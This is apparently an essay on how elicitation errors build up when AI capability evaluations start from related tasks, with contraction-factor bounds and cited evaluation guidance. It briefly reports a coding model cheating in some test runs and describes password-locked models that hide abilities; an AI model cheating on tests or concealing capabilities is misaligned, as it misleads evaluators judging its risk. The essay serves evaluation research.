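# Error accumulation in capability evaluations that start from related tasks

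## Evaluations that start from a related task

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair a fault in a large program or answer graduate-level science questions. It differs from a test of what the model tends to do when nobody pushes it either way. Developers, governments and independent testers run capability evaluations to judge how much risk a model poses, and the result they most want is often that the model cannot do some dangerous thing.

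Most evaluators reuse something from a similar earlier test, such as a prompt, a piece of software or an expected score. The next test may borrow from this one in turn, so a mistake in the first test can carry over into all the later ones. Whether the mistake grows, fades or levels off determines how much the last test is worth as evidence.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task. Evaluators write instructions, supply tools such as a command line, let the model make several attempts, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples). They also build a scaffold, the program around the model that carries out its actions, returns the results and prompts it for the next one. The gains can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, equates them to a five- to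 twentyfold increase in training compute.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on one set of general-assistant tasks, which involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the data did not support this.

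A genuine success in such a test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the given prompt, tools and allowance of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is really a claim about a test configuration. Scores are therefore often read as lower bounds. Starace notes that METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous autonomy, reads its best-known figure, the time horizon, this way. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time.

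The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Accepting the runs in which the model cheated would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Luck can inflate an estimate even more. METR also estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The result was about ten hours, which METR describes as significantly biased upward.

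Evaluators would like to know the shortfall, which is the best score the model could reach on a task under a stated elicitation budget, minus the score they obtained. If two weeks of engineering could have brought a model to 70% and the evaluators stopped at 55%, the shortfall is 15 points. The definition has to include the budget because nobody can rule out that some further trick exists. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR concedes that a team with a hundred strategies to try might find one that yields a large gain within a week. It therefore asks evaluators to vouch only that they know of no easy way to get a dramatic improvement.

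Evaluators usually see only the second term of that subtraction, but they can know both terms when researchers have deliberately hidden a model's abilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to reveal their abilities only when given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Such an experiment measures the true shortfall for each method, but deliberately hidden abilities may not resemble the ordinary reasons a model underperforms.

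### What passes along a chain

Elicitation has a warm start if it begins from the result of elicitation on a related task, and a cold start if it takes nothing from one. A series of evaluations is a chain when each starts from something obtained in the one before, and each step is a link. Evaluators who compare warm and cold starts have to state whether earlier effort counts against the budget, because a tenth task that starts with the tuning from nine others has had far more work put into it than the same task from a cold start.

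The most familiar things to carry over from a related task are elicitation settings: prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuned weights (the numbers a model learns in training). For example, an evaluator might tune a scaffold on short programming tasks and use it unchanged on long ones. But the setting may have suited only the old task. Starace was not studying chains, but the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 show how a single link could go wrong. The model did best on the easier tasks with ReAct, a plain loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. On the harder tasks, ReAct was its worst scaffold. Evaluators who chose a scaffold on the easy set and kept it for the hard one would have lost up to 28 points. However, without the spoiled runs, the gap between scaffolds on the easy set shrank from 13 points to 3, so the choice there would have been nearly arbitrary. The ReAct version also had somewhat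 different tools from the other two.

Evaluators also reuse settings across models, and the evidence for this is more favourable than for reuse across tasks. METR first developed Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions, for OpenAI's o1-preview, and later used it to measure GPT-5. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether such general scaffolds were holding newer models back by comparing them with two products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Neither product did significantly better. Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 works better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best scaffold may differ between models.

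A chain can also pass on a numerical estimate. For example, evaluators measure a model on tasks that take people an hour, then use the fitted curve to predict its success on tasks that take a day. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers gave people and AI agents a suite of 170 tasks and fitted a single number, the time horizon, across the whole suite. METR then extrapolated from its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max along the trend of earlier models, to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests a looser inference of this kind, in which a team running specialised tests also runs general benchmarks and takes good scores there as evidence about the quality of its elicitation. None of these inferences involves changing the model, so any error comes from assuming that the tasks are more alike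 than they are, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

The remaining option is to start the model from a prepared state, an intermediate point in a long task that the evaluators set up themselves. If a task consists of configuring a server and then repairing a program on it, the evaluators configure the server and test only the repair. METR's guidelines permit something similar when an easily fixable failure stops a run, in which case evaluators may patch the failure and continue from that point. However, the evaluators' server may be tidier than the one the model would have left, or may lack notes the model would have made for itself. The milestone method estimates success on a whole task from success on its stages, so any such differences affect the estimate at every stage.

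### Why evaluators reuse work

One reason is the engineering time required. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in the time-horizon paper and put less effort into the rest. Spending two engineer-weeks on each of 170 tasks would take 340 engineer-weeks, or about six and a half years of one engineer's time, for a single model.

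The other, better reason to tune on a related task is to avoid inflating the score. Evaluators who tune on the same items that they report will find settings that happen to fit those items. The newest guidance on this is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the United States and the European Union. The Network ranks this mistake among the most common and consequential in elicitation. It proposes three separate sets of items: two to five items for informal exploration, about 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score alone. The document builds on the AI Security Institute's protocol and on a draft standard that NIST, the US standards agency, released for comment in January 2026 and introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark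 Evaluations*. However, all three of the Network's sets come from one benchmark, so the items used for tuning closely resemble those used for scoring, which is not assured in a chain of related tasks. The Network also leaves tests of agents, where scaffolds matter most, largely to other guidance, including METR's.

METR's 2024 guidelines, which it appears not to have replaced, require evaluators to elicit against a development suite and then reuse the resulting agent on a test suite. On the development suite, evaluators sort the model's failures by how easily they could be fixed. Some are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, and METR expects fixes for these to work on nearly all tasks. Others are trade-offs. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one pushed to save tokens may make mistakes on the next set of tasks. "Real" failures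 have no obvious fix, and evaluators make a good-faith attempt to fix them. They continue until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or have dealt with the top five and found new ones emerging. On the test suite, they may still fix spurious failures, but they leave the real ones in the score.

If METR is right about spurious failures, their fixes should still work after a warm start, and most of the damage will come from the trade-offs. METR's review rules allow evaluators to record a trade-off as a plain failure if they fixed it on the development suite but the fix did not transfer. That seems reasonable for a single hand-off, since it keeps the test honest. In a chain, where the agent from one test becomes the starting point for the next, evaluators may lose some performance this way at every link and attribute the loss to the model each time. If the development score is much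 higher than the test score, METR says evaluators should ideally try an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether the fitting has itself lowered performance. METR also warns that it has neither run a full evaluation by this method nor confirmed the failure types by experiment, and it calls its recommendations informed guesses.

The AI Security Institute wants researchers to build on earlier work. Under its protocol, they report both positive and negative results in consistent formats so that colleagues do not repeat work. But the Institute also describes current elicitation methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks", which is a reason to be careful when starting an evaluation from a related task.

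### Which way the error leans

When evaluators fail to elicit a capability, the model looks weaker than it is. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, points out that better prompting techniques have kept raising scores, so evaluators can hardly tell whether a negative result is meaningful or will be overturned by the next technique. Because these errors all lower the estimate, they don't partly cancel over a series of tests, as random errors in both directions would.

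Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test configuration each preserve 95% of a model's capability, and the losses multiply, 63% is left. If each preserves 90%, 39% is left. Their nine features belong to a single test, and they note that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, since a good choice on one feature can make up for a poor one on another. The same arithmetic would apply to a chain if every link lost 5% and the evaluators never recovered any of it. Fresh work on each new task normally recovers some of the loss, so the accumulated error depends on how much of the inherited error this work removes (its contraction).

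Accumulated error in elicitation therefore tends to produce false absence, where evaluators take a model's failures as proof that it lacks an ability it has. This is the worst direction of error for absence claims, which put a ceiling on a model's success rate. Regulators have noticed the problem in single evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice on AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art to minimise under-elicitation.

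METR partly answers this worry with its finding that agents rarely do as well in messy real settings as on benchmarks. Some agents that solved hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capability. The same scores can still be lower bounds on what the model could do on the test tasks themselves. But the gap between benchmark and real-world performance was observed in past agents with reasonably good elicitation, and a chain with a large shortfall could exceed it.

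Training can also cause error in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning on a related task may teach the model new abilities when the evaluators meant only to elicit existing ones, so the next score measures a more capable model than the one they set out to test. METR warns against training on solutions to the test tasks for this reason, but it recommends fine-tuning in general, since someone who stole a model could fine-tune it too. Whether added ability counts as error thus depends on whom the elicitation represents. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes elicitation that stands in for a human adversary from elicitation meant to cover deployment inputs that happen to unlock dangerous behaviour. Ability gained in training belongs in the first estimate if the adversary could do the same training, but including it in the second is harder to justify. In a chain of tasks, a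 model already fine-tuned on five may have had more training than the budget for the sixth allows. It can then score above its supposed best, which makes the shortfall negative.

### Direct evidence and borrowed results

Researchers have measured parts of this problem on AI models. They have found how much scores change with the scaffold, which methods recover a hidden ability, and how success varies with task length. They have also tested the reuse of prompts, skills and fine-tuned weights, and the use of prepared states, though often for purposes other than bounding a shortfall. The official guidance covers a single hand-off, from tuning items to scoring items. No published work appears to treat a long chain of evaluations as a whole.

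The theory of what happens over a long chain of related tasks comes from other fields. Optimisation has results on tracking a best solution that keeps moving, and machine learning has a theory of classifiers that engineers retrain as their data shift. Statisticians have worked out when related measurements can improve one another, and how many consecutive failures it takes to set an upper limit on a success rate. These results depend on conditions, such as successive tasks differing only by small steps. A proof in the original setting doesn't show that a given series of AI evaluations meets those conditions, so evaluators would have to check them on their own tasks.

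## How error passes from one task to the next

A short argument from optimisation theory limits how much error a chain can build up. It treats elicitation settings as points in a space, with a distance between any two. This distance is easy to define for fine-tuned weights, which are lists of numbers, but prompts and scaffolds have no natural distance, so evaluators would have to choose one. When applied to elicitation, the result is only a model, and evaluators have to measure its constants.

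### Deriving the bound

Let bₖ be the best settings for task k within the elicitation budget, and xₖ the settings the evaluators finish with. The error eₖ is the distance between xₖ and bₖ. The drift δₖ is the distance the best settings move between tasks, from bₖ₋₁ to bₖ.

With a warm start, evaluators begin task k at xₖ₋₁, the settings they finished with on the previous task. These settings are a distance eₖ₋₁ from bₖ₋₁, the best settings for the previous task, and bₖ₋₁ is a distance δₖ from the best settings for task k. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so the evaluators start at most eₖ₋₁ + δₖ from the best settings for task k.

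Elicitation on the new task then removes some of this distance. Suppose it leaves at most a fraction ρ, the contraction factor, and adds at most ηₖ of fresh error. Fresh error might arise because the evaluators chose between two prompts after too few runs. Then

eₖ ≤ ρ(eₖ₋₁ + δₖ) + ηₖ.

The same inequality holds for eₖ₋₁, so it can replace that term, and so on back to the first task. After n links this gives

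eₙ ≤ ρⁿe₀ + (ρⁿδ₁ + ρⁿ⁻¹δ₂ + … + ρδₙ) + (ρⁿ⁻¹η₁ + ρⁿ⁻²η₂ + … + ηₙ).

The sum includes every past drift and every past fresh error, each with a weight that depends on its age. An error of 1 left over from the first task adds about 0.002 to the bound for the tenth task if ρ is 0.5, 0.39 if ρ is 0.9, and 5.2 if ρ is 1.2. If the factor differs from link to link, the powers of ρ are replaced by products of the separate factors.

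Inequalities like this are standard in time-varying optimisation, where an algorithm follows a best solution that keeps moving. *Bounds for the Tracking Error and Dynamic Regret of Inexact Online Optimization* (2023) derives one for algorithms whose errors are proportional to the size of the correction they are attempting. Such errors are covered by a larger ρ, while errors of a fixed size need the separate term η. *Distributed and Inexact Proximal Gradient Method for Online Convex Optimization* (2020) proves that an algorithm with additive errors at every step still ends up, on average, within a limited distance of the moving solution. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) also makes separate assumptions about drift and noise. The distinction is useful to evaluators because more runs per candidate prompt will reduce η but will not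 reduce the distance between the best settings for two tasks.

### Contraction factors below, at and above 1

If no drift exceeds δ and no fresh error exceeds η, the sum is a geometric series. For any ρ other than 1,

eₙ ≤ ρⁿe₀ + (ρδ + η)(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ).

When ρ is below 1, the initial error dies away and the bound levels off at (ρδ + η)/(1 − ρ), though some error remains for as long as the tasks keep changing. When ρ equals 1, elicitation on the new task removes none of the inherited error, and the bound rises by δ + η at every link. When ρ is above 1, elicitation makes the inherited error worse and the bound grows exponentially.

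Suppose the best settings move by 0.1 at each link, each round of elicitation adds 0.02 of new error, and the chain starts with no error. The bound then changes as follows.

| Contraction factor ρ | 1 link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 2.4 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 1.04 | 3.6 | 26 | none |

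Even when ρ is below 1, the limit depends heavily on its exact value. The limit at 0.9 is almost eight times the limit at 0.5, and at 0.95 it would be 2.3, twice the limit at 0.9. Evaluators who measured ρ as 0.9 ± 0.05 would therefore have little idea what limit to expect. A short pilot would not help much either, because the bound for 0.9 eventually levels off and the bound for 1 does not, but after five links they still differ by only 0.15.

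### Whether the worst case happens

The bound is exact in some cases, though it might be far too pessimistic in others because the triangle inequality allows for the worst-case direction. *Tracking Solutions of Time-Varying Variational Inequalities* (Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán, 2026) covers a class of problems that includes minimising a function and finding the equilibrium of a game. One of its examples is a bowl-shaped function, (x − cₜ)²/2, whose lowest point cₜ moves the same distance b in the same direction every time. The example tracks this point with gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill. If the step size is 1 − C, each step leaves exactly the fraction C of the distance to the lowest point.

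Suppose C = 0.5, b = 0.1, and we start at the lowest point. The lowest point moves 0.1 away, and the step halves the gap to 0.05. The lowest point then moves another 0.1, which widens the gap to 0.15, and the step halves it to 0.075. The next step leaves a gap of 0.0875, and the gap after each step approaches 0.1, which is the limit ρδ/(1 − ρ) that the bound gives when there is no fresh error. If every step also fell short by a further 0.02, the gap would approach 0.14, as in the table.

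Hadiji and colleagues measure the gap before each step, when the function has already moved, so their limit is b/(1 − C), or 0.2 in this case. The two limits always differ by exactly the drift in one step. Both conventions are common, as Kamijima, Marumo and Takeda (2025) point out in *A Simple yet Highly Accurate Prediction-Correction Algorithm for Time-Varying Optimization*. They prefer to measure before the update, because enough further steps can make the error afterwards arbitrarily small. In a capability evaluation, the error after elicitation determines the reported score, while the error before it is the error evaluators would have if they reused the old settings without new work.

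Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020), in *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods*, had already shown that the limit for gradient descent is exact on a similar example. They express it through the condition number κ, the ratio of the function's steepest curvature to its shallowest. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent trails the moving solution by up to (κ + 1)/2 drifts, measured before the step. A condition number of 19, which corresponds to a contraction factor of 0.9, gives ten drifts. They also construct a sequence of functions on which every method that uses one gradient per time step must trail by at least (√κ − 1)/2 drifts, or about 1.7 for the same κ. A better method can therefore reduce the lag considerably, but in the worst case no method limited to one gradient per time step can eliminate it.

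The worst case occurs only if the best settings keep moving in one direction. With ρ at 0.9 and no fresh error, the error after each round would settle at 0.9 if the best settings moved steadily by 0.1, but at about 0.05 if they moved back and forth between two points 0.1 apart. Hadiji and colleagues therefore call the guarantee from contraction vacuous for problems that repeat in a cycle, and they design other algorithms for such problems. Fresh errors can cancel too. If they are random and independent, with a typical size of 0.02, they build up to about 0.05 at ρ = 0.9, while the bound allows 0.2. Evaluators can't count on much cancellation of drift when they arrange tasks from short to long or from easy to hard, because the best settings may then keep moving the same way. For example, each task may need a larger token allowance than the shorter one before it.

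### More work on each task

Evaluators can lower the contraction factor by working longer on each task. If one step of elicitation leaves a fraction ρ of the error, K steps leave ρᴷ. Kamijima and colleagues use this rule to calculate how many steps of gradient descent a guarantee requires. At ρ = 0.9, seven steps remove just over half of the inherited error.

If each of the K steps also adds a fresh error of η, the limit is the sum of ρᴷδ/(1 − ρᴷ), from drift, and η/(1 − ρ), from the steps themselves. With the values used in the table and ρ = 0.9, going from one step to seven reduces the drift part from 0.9 to 0.09. The part from the steps stays at 0.2 however many steps the evaluators take. To reduce it, they have to make each step more careful, perhaps by comparing prompts over more runs. If the fresh error enters only once per task, such as in the final choice of a prompt, seven steps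 reduce the whole limit to 0.13.

A warm start can reach a given accuracy in fewer steps. Suppose each step leaves 90% of the distance to the best settings, fresh error is negligible, and evaluators want to finish within 0.05 of those settings. If the previous task ended with an error of 0.05 and the best settings have since drifted by 0.1, evaluators start at most 0.15 away and need 11 steps. From a generic prompt at a distance of 10, they would need 51. Ten tasks would then take 510 steps from cold starts, compared with 150 for a chain in which only the first start is cold. The saving depends on the tasks being related, and a warm start would save nothing if the best settings for successive tasks were 10 apart.

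Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a large reduction in computation of this kind in *HamiFormer*, a program that predicts the motion of colliding balls. The program repeatedly solves a set of equations by refining its previous solution. With one refinement each time, it was nearly as accurate as a reference version with sixteen, and its average excess loss was 0.19% over 192 steps of motion. However, the reference version did not start from scratch either, and solving known equations is a much more clearly defined task than tuning a prompt.

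The error from a cold start does not depend on anything that went wrong earlier, an advantage that a count of steps doesn't capture. A cold start is also the better choice when only the last task matters. By the tenth task, the chain above has used 150 steps. If the evaluators had spent them all on the tenth task, practically no error would remain, even from a distance of 10. For the same reason, inserting intermediate tasks does not help if the contraction factor is the same everywhere, because the early steps go towards settings that soon become out of date. Ten steps spent directly on a task at a distance of 1 leave an error of 0.35, but one step on each of ten evenly spaced tasks along the way leaves up to 0.59. Intermediate tasks can still be worthwhile if evaluators need their scores anyway, or if elicitation only works from a nearby start.

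If the tasks change in a regular way, evaluators might do better to extrapolate from earlier solutions, as Kamijima and colleagues do, than to start from the latest one. In the simplest version, they double the latest solution and subtract the one before it, which repeats the last change. Evaluators could extrapolate a token allowance this way if it has grown steadily with task length. However, extrapolation magnifies inherited errors. With two earlier solutions, the errors can reach three times their usual size, so the guarantee holds only if the work on each task leaves less than a third of the starting error. With three earlier solutions, the work must leave less than a seventh. The algorithm also rejects any extrapolated start that lies too far from the last solution.

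### From distance to shortfall

Evaluators care more about lost score than about distance. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, settings at a distance eₙ from the best ones score at most L × eₙ below the best score, apart from random variation due to the finite number of runs.

If L is 50 percentage points, an error of 0.14, the limit at ρ = 0.5, allows a shortfall of 7 points. An error of 1.1, the limit at ρ = 0.9, allows 55 points. The bound of 3.6 after ten links at ρ = 1.2 would allow 180 points, which is more than any score can lose, so that bound is of no use to evaluators.

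Small errors may lower the score by less than this. If the score varies smoothly with the settings, it is almost flat near its maximum, and Madden and colleagues use the standard result that the loss in score is then at most half the maximum curvature times the square of the distance from the best settings. With a curvature of 100 points per squared unit, an error of 0.14 would lower the score by at most one point, although an error of 1.1 could still lower it by 60. This tighter bound fails if the best settings lie at the edge of what the budget permits. If a model would keep improving with more tokens than the budget allows, its score is still rising at the limit, and even a slightly smaller allowance lowers the score in proportion.

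The conversion works in only one direction. A low score loss does not imply a small distance from the best settings, because nearly every prompt may succeed on an easy task. Evaluators could get a perfect score on such a task with settings far from the best ones, then carry that whole distance over to a harder task, where it affects the score. If they track only the scores along a chain, they can therefore miss the error.

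Pass/fail scoring can make the conversion impossible. A single run of a single task scores either 0 or 1, so an arbitrarily small change in settings may change the score by the full amount, and no finite L covers such a jump. Evaluators can often avoid this by using an average over many tasks or the probability of success, which they estimate from repeated runs. Estimating a probability near 50% to within ten percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, takes about a hundred runs. Some jumps remain even after averaging. For example, if a scaffold rejects any answer in the wrong format, a prompt with one missing instruction may fail every time.

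Long tasks can also make L very large without making it infinite. If a task has twenty stages that must all succeed, and the stages succeed or fail independently, then lowering the success rate per stage from 99% to 97% lowers the success rate on the whole task from 82% to 54%. A setting that lowers the score on a short task by two points can therefore lower it by more than 25 points on a long one, so an L measured at the beginning of a chain may be much too low by the end.

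### Measuring the constants

Evaluators could estimate ρ by starting elicitation on one task from several settings and comparing how far apart the settings are before and after. They could estimate η by starting from the best settings they know and measuring how far further elicitation moves from them. Drift is harder to estimate because they need the best settings for both tasks, and finding those takes the thorough work that a warm start is supposed to avoid. They might do that work for a sample of links and assume the others are similar.

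In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a measurement in language models. They had a model answer a set of questions, asked it the same questions again so that it could revise its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. According to their theory, each round shrinks the gap between the current accuracy and a final value to a fixed fraction of its previous size. This fraction, the contraction factor, is the chance that the model keeps a correct answer minus the chance that it corrects a wrong one. A model that keeps 90% of its correct answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones would have a contraction factor of 0.6, and its accuracy would approach 75%. The predicted curves fitted the measured ones closely for eight models, mostly small or by now old, on eight datasets.

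Yang and colleagues also set the starting accuracy of one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, to values from 0 to 100%. It converged to the same final accuracy each time, so the starting error disappeared. But the question set stayed the same throughout, so the experiment included no drift, and it showed a gap in accuracy shrinking rather than a distance between settings.

The final value also depends on the procedure and may not be the best the model can do. When the researchers added a perfect checker that stopped the revisions once an answer was correct, accuracy rose past the old final value towards 100%. Evaluators who saw several starting points lead to the same score might mistake the limit of their method for the model's limit. In the recursion, η has to include the gap between these two limits, which recurs with every new task.

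## When the contraction assumption holds and when it fails

The recursion gives a useful limit only if the contraction factor is below 1. Optimisation theorists can prove that the factor is below 1 for particular algorithms, but their proofs rest on conditions that may fail in capability evaluations.

### Four conditions

The best settings must change continuously as the task changes. In *A Parametric Non-Convex Decomposition Algorithm for Real-Time and Distributed NMPC*, Hours and Jones (2014) ensure this by requiring strong regularity, which means that when the problem changes slightly, exactly one solution lies near the old one, at a distance of no more than a fixed multiple of the change. Their method is meant for controllers that repeatedly recompute a machine's best course of action, each time starting from the previous answer.

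The starting point must also lie inside the basin, the region within a distance r of the best settings from which elicitation moves towards them. The basin is the whole space for a bowl-shaped function, but it may be small for prompts and scaffolds. An evaluator who starts from a prompt that makes the model answer immediately could refine the wording for days without finding a prompt that makes the model write and run a program.

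Evaluators must also do enough work on each task. A companion paper, *A Parametric Multi-Convex Splitting Technique with Application to Real-Time NMPC* (Hours and Jones, 2014), proves that the error stays bounded if the problem changes slowly, the first starting point is close enough to the solution, and the algorithm takes enough steps each time. In the paper's simulation of an electric motor, which fixed the number of computing steps per second, longer intervals between updates at first reduced the error because each update got more steps. Beyond a certain interval, the error rose sharply because the old solution was too far from the new one for extra steps to help. Part of the reason was that the algorithm updates one group of variables only once per interval.

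Finally, elicitation needs feedback from the new task. A controller has the equations of the new problem, but evaluators learn about a new task only by running the model on it, so they have little information to guide them if they can't run the model on the task or if every attempt fails.

### How much drift the basin allows

Suppose that elicitation on one task starts within r of the best settings. It then leaves an error of at most ρr + η. The best settings move by at most δ before the next task, which therefore starts at most ρr + η + δ away. This new start is inside the basin if ρr + η + δ ≤ r, or

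(δ + η)/(1 − ρ) ≤ r.

If the condition holds and the first start is inside the basin, every later start is too, because the same argument applies at each link. The left-hand side is the largest starting distance that a long chain approaches if it begins with no error.

With ρ = 0.5, η = 0.02 and r = 0.3, the condition holds for drifts up to 0.13. A drift of 0.1 gives 0.24, which is below r, while a drift of 0.15 gives 0.34, which exceeds it.

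A chain that violates the condition may still work for the first few tasks. With a drift of 0.15 and no initial error, the worst-case starting distances for the first four tasks are 0.15, 0.245, 0.293 and 0.316. Only the fourth is outside the basin, so a pilot of three links would not detect the problem. Once a starting point is outside the basin, the recursion no longer applies, and elicitation may settle on very different settings.

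More work on each task can help. If a second round of elicitation reduced ρ to 0.25 without adding to η, the drift of 0.15 would give 0.23, which satisfies the condition. But even if ρ were zero, the condition would still require that δ + η not exceed r. When a single drift is larger than the basin, evaluators need intermediate tasks to divide it into smaller steps.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, prove the same condition without fresh error, δ ≤ (1 − ρ)r, for a single coefficient in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The coefficient scales the model's preference for the better answer, and its ideal value changes as the model changes. Their controller adjusts the coefficient at every step to hold a measure of the learning signal at a target level.

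In Qu and colleagues' set-up, the contraction factor near the ideal coefficient is |1 − 0.4u|, where u is the controller's update rate. The factor is 0.6 at a rate of 1, 1 at a rate of 5, and 2.2 at a rate of 8. They tried these rates on two models with eight billion parameters. The signal stayed close to its target at a rate of 1, fluctuated much more at 5, and failed to track the target reliably at 8. At a rate of 0.01, where the factor is 0.996, the signal often fell below the target and recovered slowly. This is good evidence for the theory when a single number follows a known rule, but evaluators adjust many things at once and have no such rule.

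### A better strategy outside the basin

The guarantees from Hours and Jones concern local solutions, which need only satisfy the conditions for a best point in their own neighbourhood. A chain can miss a much better solution elsewhere even when every local measurement looks perfect.

As an invented example, suppose each task is a set of questions, where a fraction s require calculation and the rest require recall. With strategy A, the model answers from memory and gets only the recall questions right. With strategy B, it writes a program for every question and gets only the calculations right. The scaffold allows only one strategy per task, so A scores 1 − s and B scores s.

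Evaluators begin at s = 0, where A is perfect, and raise s by 0.1 at each link. On every task they refine the wording of the prompt for A. The best wording never changes, so they measure no drift. One round of refinement recovers it from any similar wording, so they measure a contraction factor of zero.

| Task s | Score of A | Score of B | Shortfall of a chain that keeps A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
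| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best settings jump from A to B at s = 0.5, which breaks the continuity condition. Smaller steps between tasks would not help, because the jump stays the same size. The evaluators can't detect the problem from the scores, which fall steadily from 1 to 0, just as they would if the tasks were becoming too hard for the model. At s = 1, they report that the model can't answer any of the questions, when it could answer all of them with settings B.

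*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a small language model that learned strategies of this limited kind. The model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. The target task had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the training data mixed target examples with an equal number of easier ones. When the easier examples had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer. When their branches had only two nodes, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. Both strategies solved the easier task but failed on the target. Training on the target alone also failed, so adding the easier examples made no difference.

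### When every attempt fails

Training on the target alone failed because of how the model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program rewards its successes. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes the attempts that scored above the average more likely. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

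If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, this chance is at least 83% for any p between 20% and 80%, the range that *DRIFT* (2026) treats as reliably informative. It drops to 7.7% when p is 1%, and to 0.8% when p is 0.1%. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that the signal is strongest at a success rate of 50%.

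Without a signal, the weights don't change, so the contraction factor for that link is 1 and the whole inherited error passes to the next task. Prompt tuning has the same problem if evaluators look only at scores, because they have no reason to prefer one prompt when every candidate scores zero. Evaluators who read the transcripts have an advantage over an algorithm because they can see when a failed attempt got nine of ten steps right.

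Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on the ten-branch task, including three that other researchers had designed to use feedback better. None achieved a single success. Two of the methods give credit for intermediate steps by continuing from each step and counting successes, so without any successes they had no credit to give. The researchers then used more capable models to do the counting for one of these methods. At least half of the steps now produced a signal, but the training still failed, and the model often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the more capable models were too unlike the model in training. All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

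Ordinary reinforcement learning solved the target when the researchers mixed in better-chosen easier examples, with five branches of five nodes. A model trained only on these easier examples already scored about 65% on the target. The warm start reached a score that a cold start with the same method never approached, though the training may have taught the ability rather than elicited it. Mixing in all three easier versions also worked, so the researchers did not have to know in advance which one would help. They tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one type of puzzle, and they leave open whether the finding extends to mathematics or programming.

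Another remedy is to make the target easier during training. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solves only about 35% of a set of hard problems within sixteen attempts. Giving the model the first part of a reference solution made a substantial fraction of the unsolved training problems learnable. The model received no partial solutions in the final tests.

Evaluators who fine-tune in this way can check whether they had any feedback. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises engineers to record, from the first training step, how many groups contain only identical results. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's performance across training checkpoints. Weaker models fail on more problems, so the correlation doesn't prove that the missing signal held them back. But if nearly every group failed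 in an evaluation, a low score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the model could have learned from a better start.

### Damage from earlier training

Even with plenty of feedback, a network may retain effects of its earlier training. Ash and Adams (2020) trained image classifiers on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These classifiers were less accurate on new images than classifiers trained on the full dataset from the start. The starting point had this effect even though the drift was small, since the second task only added more images of the same kind.

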